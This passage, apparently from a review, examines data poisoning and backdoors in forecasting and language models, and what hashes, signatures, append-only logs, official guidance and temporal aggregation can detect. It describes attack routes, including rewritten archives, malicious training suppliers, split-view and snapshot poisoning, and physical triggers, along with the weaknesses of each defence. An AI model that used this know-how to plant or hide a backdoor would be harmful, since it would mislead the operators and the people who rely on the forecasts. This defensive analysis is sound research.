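An attacker who alters an archive but doesn't control training has less freedom. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that data poisoning probably can't produce an undetectable backdoor, because filters such as Spectral can find traces of poisoning in classifiers. That reasoning is weaker for forecasting models, where Spectral was largely ineffective.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, makes a more general argument. If ordinary training can learn from poisoned examples which inputs are triggered, a defender with equally many examples, correctly labelled as triggered or not, could learn the same rule by running the same training. An attacker therefore can't use poisoned examples to plant a rule that is easy for the model to learn but impossibly hard for such a defender.

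Kaneko tested the argument on four language models, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the secret rule depended on one position in the list, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93%. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, neither set of models did better than guessing.

The proof assumes that information about the trigger enters training only through the labels, and it excludes inputs optimised against a secret. In forecasting, the attacker writes the inputs as well as the labels, and overlapping windows aren't independent examples, as the proof requires, so the result applies only loosely. The proof also assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger. An auditor with only a model has none, but a team that had logged several triggered inputs during an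 attack could use them to train a detector for new ones.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some defences could in principle work without any knowledge of the trigger. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that estimates the answer to an input without using the model's own answer to it. The method picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with the original and extrapolates linearly from the model's answers to them. Random inputs rarely activate a backdoor, and taking the median of many such estimates limits the effect of any that do.

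The basic version assumes that the true relation is nearly linear and that inputs are spread evenly over a known region. Rush-hour traffic fits neither assumption, and if it were nearly linear, a team with clean data could fit its own linear model. The basic version also magnifies errors. A PEMS03 input has 4,296 numbers, so guaranteeing an answer within 10 vehicles of the reference requires a model accurate to about 0.0001 vehicles on most inputs, while real models miss by about 17.

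## Where can historical data be altered, and what can provenance checks prove?

Statistical checks examine the values themselves, which makes poisoning hard to detect when an attacker chooses believable ones. Provenance checks use the record of where each value came from, who changed it and when. They can expose a rewritten reading even if the new value looks ordinary, as long as someone kept evidence of the old one, but they can't establish that the first recorded value was true.

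### From the road to the training set

A traffic count goes through several stages before it is used to train a model. A detector makes the measurement, a communications link carries it, and a database stores it. Staff or software may later correct it or fill in missing values next to it. Another organisation may download the series and pass it on, and an outside company may train the model.

| Stage | Who could alter the data | Check that could expose it | What the check would miss |
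|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | anyone who can reach the detector | comparison with an independent record | changes smaller than the two records' usual disagreement |
| Transmission | someone who intercepts or imitates the link | signature made at the detector | a false measurement from a genuine detector |
| Storage | an intruder or an employee with write access | hash kept elsewhere, append-only log | changes made before the first hash |
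| Correction and backfilling | staff, contractors, or someone using their accounts | signed revisions, dated snapshots | a false correction with a plausible reason |
| Third-party supply | the supplier, or whoever controls its sources | publisher's hash, comparison with the original | poison already there when the publisher computed the hash |
| Outsourced training | the training company | repeating the training run and comparing the models | tampering that the repeat run reproduces |

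Kotowski and colleagues write that an attacker could poison a satellite telemetry forecaster by intercepting the link or changing data on servers. The correction stage is harder to protect because operators are supposed to change old values there. They recalibrate detectors, delete faulty readings and backfill (insert readings that arrived late). An attacker with a maintenance contractor's password could rewrite months of history without breaking any rule the database enforces.

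Checks on the archive cannot detect a backdoor inserted during outsourced training. BadTime leaves the stored series unchanged, so every hash and signature on it remains valid. The client could ask for the code, settings and random numbers behind the training run, repeat it and compare the resulting models, but this would use the computing power the client was trying to save. The client would also have to choose the random numbers, because one of Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors tampers only with them. NIST describes another attack, on dropout (the random switching-off of parts of a network during training), that lowers a classifier's accuracy on chosen classes. NIST calls protection against a malicious supplier of models a critical open problem, partly because the randomness in training makes the process hard to verify.

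### Access to the history, then to the live feed

To use most backdoors, an attacker needs access at two different times. An intruder who plants a backdoor by rewriting the archive in April can't use it until they can also put the trigger into the live inputs, perhaps in September. A malicious training company also needs this later access. After training, the attacker described by Xiang and colleagues can reach only a few of the deployed model's inputs, by tampering with sensors or smart meters, imitating their readings in transit, or compromising a data feed further upstream.

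If the team retrains on its own live data, someone who controls the detectors or the link already has both kinds of access.

Because the attacker needs live access to deliver the trigger, the defender has a second chance to stop the attack. If the forecasting software accepts only readings with a valid signature from the detector, an attacker can't deliver the trigger by imitating the link, even if the model already has a backdoor. They would have to interfere with the detectors themselves. That seems impractical for the 107 detectors BackTime uses on PEMS03, but not for the two that BadTime usually uses.

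Signatures also don't stop a trigger produced by real events. NIST cites work by Wenger and colleagues, who used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for backdoored face recognition. A large electricity customer could perhaps do something similar by switching equipment on and off so that its own meter recorded the trigger. Every reading would be genuine, so a second meter would agree with the first. BackTime, TDBA and BadTime have only been tested on recorded datasets, and it is unknown whether anyone could reproduce their triggers this way.

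### A rewritten month and a false reading

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash if the hash function is a modern one. A digital signature adds a secret key, so a valid signature also shows that the data came from a holder of that key.

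Suppose a traffic authority closes its March file on 1 April, with 8,928 five-minute readings from each of 358 detectors. It computes a hash of the file and gives the hash to a separate office. In June, an intruder rewrites parts of the file, changing a count at 8:05 on 10 March from 350 to 200. When the training software recomputes the hash in July, it doesn't match the original, and training stops. Changing the count from 350 to 349 would have had the same effect, so BackTime's limits on the size of its edits wouldn't help it avoid detection by this check.

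One hash for the whole month doesn't show which reading changed. The authority could instead compute one hash per detector per day, so that a mismatch points to a particular detector and day. March would need 11,098 hashes, which take up about 355 kilobytes at 32 bytes each, a common hash length.

Suppose that on 10 April somebody interferes with detector 12 so that it registers 200 vehicles while 350 pass. The detector signs its reading as usual, so the signature is valid. The authority includes the 200 in its April file, and the hash it computes on 1 May covers the false value. Every later check of the unchanged file passes. If an engineer discovers the fault and enters 350, the hash no longer matches and the check flags the correction.

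| What happened | True count | Stored count | Detector's signature | Original hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder rewrites March in June | 350 | 200 | doesn't match | doesn't match |
| Detector 12 miscounts in April | 350 | 200 | valid | matches |
| Engineer corrects the April count | 350 | 350 | doesn't match | doesn't match |

It is safer to hash readings as they arrive, because a hash of the file made on 1 April would include anything an intruder had changed on 20 March. The signature has to cover the detector's identity and the time as well as the count. Otherwise an attacker could record a signed count of 200 on a quiet Sunday and replay it on Monday morning.

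Averaging and totalling make signatures harder to check. Each five-minute value in the PeMS datasets combines ten 30-second readings, so even if every reading were signed, nobody could check the signatures against the combined value alone. The operator would have to keep the raw readings, or the program that combines them would have to sign its output and would then need protection too.

### Logs and dated snapshots

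An intruder who can rewrite both the March file and its stored hash leaves no mismatch. An append-only log makes this harder by linking each entry to the one before:

hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n−1, contents of entry n)

H is the hash function. If someone changes the entry for 1 April, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. Anyone who saved a later hash can detect the change. An administrator who controls the entire log could still recompute the chain from that entry onwards, so an outside party needs to hold a recent hash.

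*AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and its partners, recommends a signed, append-only ledger of data changes. The original data should carry a signature, and whoever revises the data should sign the revision. An updated value goes in as a new entry, with the change documented. The software checks the database's certificate each time it reads data for a training run, and if the check fails, the team aborts training and audits the whole database. The guidance recognizes that a team may sometimes need to delete old material that is no longer relevant.

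Comparing dated snapshots shows what a revision changed. If the copy from 1 April has 350 for 8:05 on 10 March and the copy from 1 July has 200, somebody changed the value in between. A month of readings from 358 detectors is about 3.2 million numbers, or 13 megabytes at four bytes each, so complete monthly copies take little storage.

Comparing the archive with an earlier clean copy would detect an attack on the archive far better than the anomaly detectors would. If BackTime's 470 injections in the PEMS03 training period don't overlap, they change about 553,000 readings. The comparison would list nearly all of them, whereas GDN on that dataset would find roughly 7% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The list would also contain legitimate revisions, but those probably look different. A recalibration might raise every reading from one sensor by 5%, while BackTime's edits would appear as runs of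 11 readings that start at the same moment in the same 107 channels.

A smaller attack could be harder to detect, particularly if the attacker entered the changes as a series of corrections for faulty detectors. Investigators could then at least use the signature on each revision to identify which account to examine. Comparing stored versions would not reveal poison that came in through the live feed, because the false value would be the first one stored.

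### A thermometer in Paris

In April 2026, a weather station at Paris Charles de Gaulle airport appears to have recorded a false reading at the source. According to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*, the temperature on 15 April had peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and begun to fall. It then rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, while humidity dropped abruptly. The station had recorded a similar spike of about 4°C on the evening of 6 April.

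People were betting on the day's highest temperature at this station through Polymarket, an online prediction market. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports winnings of $14,000 on the first spike and $20,000 on the second. Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police. Nobody has confirmed the cause. Members of a weather forum suggested a battery-powered hairdryer, and the meteorologist Ruben Hallali also thought a heating device was the most likely explanation.

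If so, the thermometer may have correctly measured air that really was hot. A signature on the reading would have been valid, and a later hash check would have passed. The damage to a training set would depend on how the archive stores temperature. Hourly averages would mostly smooth out a spike of a few minutes. A table of daily highs would overstate the high for 15 April by 3.1°C, and a model that predicts electricity demand from temperature would treat the day as warmer than it was.

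The spikes stood out because no neighbouring station recorded similar changes, according to Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026). Hallali noticed them because his company monitors the station for insurance contracts whose payouts depend on its readings, and members of Infoclimat, a French weather association, reported both spikes to Météo-France. Conditions favoured detection because the jumps were large, money depended on them and enthusiasts were watching. A road detector that reads 15% low for an hour would probably attract less attention.

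An independent traffic record could still catch some of BackTime's edits. Suppose a second counter on the same road usually agrees with the first to within 30 vehicles. If the false target pattern keeps the recorded count near 200 while real traffic climbs to 350, the gap of 150 is easy to see. The comparison would miss the trigger, which changes a reading by at most 20 in this example, but finding the target pattern is enough to locate the injection. If real traffic had stayed near 200, the target pattern would differ from it by at most about 40 vehicles, only slightly more than the usual difference between the counters.

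The second record also has to be independent in practice. Two counters that share a contractor, a communications link or a database can both be wrong for the same reason. On 19 April, Polymarket switched its Paris temperature bets to a different airport, Le Bourget, but critics quoted by Ta Nea objected that the market still depended on a single data provider. With a second provider and a rule for resolving disagreements, someone heating one thermometer with a hairdryer would have had to heat another as well.

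### What the official guidance recommends

The NSA wrote its guidance with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and security agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced the guidance on 22 May 2025 and encouraged critical infrastructure operators, among others, to review it. These operators include electricity and transport companies that depend on forecasts, but the guidance covers AI systems in general and has no separate advice for time series.

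Its recommendations on hashes, signatures and ledgers fit an archive of sensor readings well. It also notes that a valid record of origin doesn't prove accuracy, and quotes a warning that content credentials, which attach a signed history of edits to a file, can't show by themselves whether the content is true. It suggests requiring suppliers to certify formally that their data and models are free from *known* compromised data. That is a weak promise, since a supplier who never checked for poisoning could sign it honestly.

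The advice on separating poisoning from drift is less reliable. NSA and its partners say that slow, gradual changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt, dramatic ones an attack. This may help with crude sabotage. However, Rubinstein and colleagues made their "Boiling Frog" attack gradual on purpose, so an operator who followed the rule literally would mistake it for drift and retrain on the poisoned data. The operator would also investigate new roadworks as a possible attack, because they can change traffic overnight. A backdoor may also barely affect the statistics that a team monitors.

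The guidance also proposes using anomaly detection to remove malicious data before training, but anomaly detection did little against BackTime. It also suggests adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data. The agencies say this works only if few examples are poisoned, but at BackTime's usual rate, up to a fifth of the training windows contain the trigger and at least some of the target pattern.

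In a taxonomy published two months earlier, NIST recommends countering targeted poisoning with access controls, data sanitisation (removing suspicious examples), and records of provenance and integrity. For poisoning that degrades the whole model, it describes sanitising a dataset first and protecting it afterwards. In forecasting, this order could create false confidence, because if the filters miss a backdoor, a signature added afterwards certifies the poisoned archive as the approved version.

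NIST also describes poison forensics, which traces an attack on a deployed model back to the training examples responsible. With good records, a team that had traced a false forecast to 300 stretches of data could look up which detector, account or supplier they came from, and then examine everything else from the same source.

Signatures and logs don't help with years of history that nobody signed. A team can hash its old archive today and prevent further changes, but it would need backups, paper reports or another agency's copies to check whether the data had already been altered. The NSA guidance recommends these practices but doesn't give figures for how many organisations have adopted them.

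### Using the age of the data

Many defences assume that an attacker can poison only a small number of examples. That assumption does not suit a compromised feed, which can deliver false readings every five minutes without extra effort by the attacker. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, NeurIPS 2023) instead limits the time available to the attacker and allows any number of poisoned examples within it.

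Their method relies on each example's birth date, the time at which it became available for collection. They measure an attack in two ways:

earliness = end of data collection − birth date of the earliest poisoned example + 1

duration = birth date of the latest poisoned example − birth date of the earliest + 1

If data collection ends in December and somebody poisoned the feed from August to October, the attack's earliness is five months and its duration is three. The central assumption is that an attacker can't set birth dates directly, so an attack that began in August can't produce an example dated May. An attacker may still give a genuine example a later birth date by blocking it and resubmitting it later.

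The defence, temporal aggregation, trains a new classifier each month on the latest *n* months of data, and the latest *k* classifiers vote on the answer. An attack that began τ months ago can affect at most τ classifiers. An attack that lasted τ months can affect at most τ + *n* − 1, because each poisoned month is in the training data of *n* consecutive classifiers.

Suppose 24 classifiers are each trained on a different month of news headlines, and 20 of them label a new headline "politics" while four label it "world news". An attacker who corrupted seven of those months could switch at most seven votes, which would still leave politics ahead 13 to 11. The label is therefore safe from any attack that began within the last seven months or lasted no more than seven months. If each classifier is trained on three months of data, the limit on duration drops to five months.

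Wang and Feizi evaluated this on 191,939 HuffPost headlines in 41 categories, published between February 2012 and December 2017. They tested on the last 35 months, always training on earlier ones. With each classifier trained on one month of data and 24 classifiers voting, they report guarantees for a sizeable share of the test headlines against attacks that started up to 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. They calculated these guarantees from the votes on data they assumed to be clean, without carrying out poisoning attacks. They tested only classification, so we don't know how well the method would work for forecasting.

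Forecasts are numbers, so something like a median would have to replace the majority vote. With 25 monthly models, the median is the 13th-lowest forecast. If six models have a backdoor and all forecast too low, the median becomes the seventh-lowest of the 19 clean forecasts instead of the tenth. If all six forecast too high, it becomes the 13th-lowest. The attacker can shift the median but can't push it outside the range of the clean forecasts. That range may be wide when the clean models disagree, and the trigger still puts false readings into the input of all 25 models, so even the clean ones may forecast badly.

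Training only on a short period can leave out useful data. For the headlines, the baseline classifier was slightly more accurate on average when trained on the latest month alone (54.09%) than on the latest 12 (53.15%). But with a year of data, accuracy rose from 52.30% to 62.26% on travel headlines and fell from 59.00% to 25.56% on world news. Traffic forecasting involves the same trade-off, since a model trained only on data from March reflects current road layouts but has no examples of Christmas traffic.

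Backfilling could break the assumption about birth dates. If a team uses the time of measurement as the birth date, an intruder in June can insert poison that appears to date from the previous January. Wang and Feizi also allow the birth date to be the date the collector first received the example, which is much safer for a sensor archive. A revised reading then gets a new birth date, which the team can assign only if it has the logs or snapshots described above.

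Temporal aggregation would also give some protection against a rewritten archive, because a team normally keeps its old monthly models instead of retraining them. If the team trained the March model in early April, changing the March data in June doesn't affect that model. But this defense depends on the poisoning lasting a limited time, so it doesn't help if the attacker was present throughout. BackTime's experiments spread poison over the entire training period, and a detector compromised for two years would corrupt all 24 monthly models.

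### Pretrained models and public collections

A team that downloads a pretrained forecaster depends on other people's checks of the training data. The developer may have pooled thousands of series from different publishers, filled gaps and put the series on a common time step. Dataset names alone are not enough to verify this work. Operators revise their archives, so two developers could both list PeMS but have trained on different numbers. A useful record would give each series' original publisher, download date and hash, along with every later change and the program that made it.

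The NSA guidance calls for developers of foundation models, which others adapt to their own tasks, to give assurances about their data and sources. It advises caution with models that lack these assurances. It also states that no precise method exists for filtering malicious data out of very large collections, and describes such filtering as a best-effort task.

The guidance's examples of attacks on public collections involve images and text. Some image datasets are lists of web links, and a person who buys an expired domain can replace the images behind its links. The guidance calls this split-view poisoning. Gaining control of enough of a dataset to poison it often costs about $1,000, and in some cases as little as $60. Wikipedia publishes snapshots at known times, so someone who edits pages just before a snapshot can get false text into it before other editors react. One analysis estimated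 that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

Time series collections would be vulnerable to split-view poisoning only if they linked to outside files without recording their hashes. A collector who downloads from a public sensor portal on a fixed schedule faces a risk closer to that of Wikipedia snapshots. If somebody falsifies readings shortly before the download and the operator corrects them a week later, the collection will still contain the false readings. Downloading the data again after a few months and comparing the copies would expose this.

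For data from the open web, the agencies suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many websites, since an attacker would have to change them all. That rule works badly for measurements because ten websites may all carry the same series from one detector. Their agreement shows only that they copied it correctly.

The published forecasting attacks don't show how much of such a collection an attacker would need to alter. BackTime, TDBA and BadTime poison the data for the victim's own task, whereas any one sensor network is a small part of a large pool. Adapting a pretrained model on clean local data may not remove a backdoor. NIST mentions latent backdoors, which are designed to survive when the victim retrains the last few layers of a network on clean data, although that research concerned images.

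### Known cases

NIST considers poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training, but its taxonomy lists three documented cases. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. In the third case, somebody submitted many slightly different copies of a ransomware program to a virus-sharing platform so that the malware-detection service VirusTotal would misclassify that ransomware family.

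None of these systems made forecasts, so NIST's March 2025 list contains no real case of a forecasting backdoor. Kotowski and colleagues based their satellite competition on a threat they had identified with European Space Agency engineers, but they don't report any such attack on a real spacecraft.

The Paris case shows that a person with a financial motive may be able to falsify an official sensor's readings without breaking into any computer. It isn't an example of a backdoor either, since the apparent aim was to win bets on the recorded temperature and none of the news reports mentions a forecasting model that learned from the spikes.

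In all three of NIST's cases, the attackers submitted poisoned data through the system's normal inputs after its release and relied on the operator to keep updating the model, so they didn't have to alter a stored archive. The equivalent for a forecasting team is a live feed that automatically becomes training data. A hash computed on arrival wouldn't expose false readings in that feed, because it can only show whether the data changed afterward.
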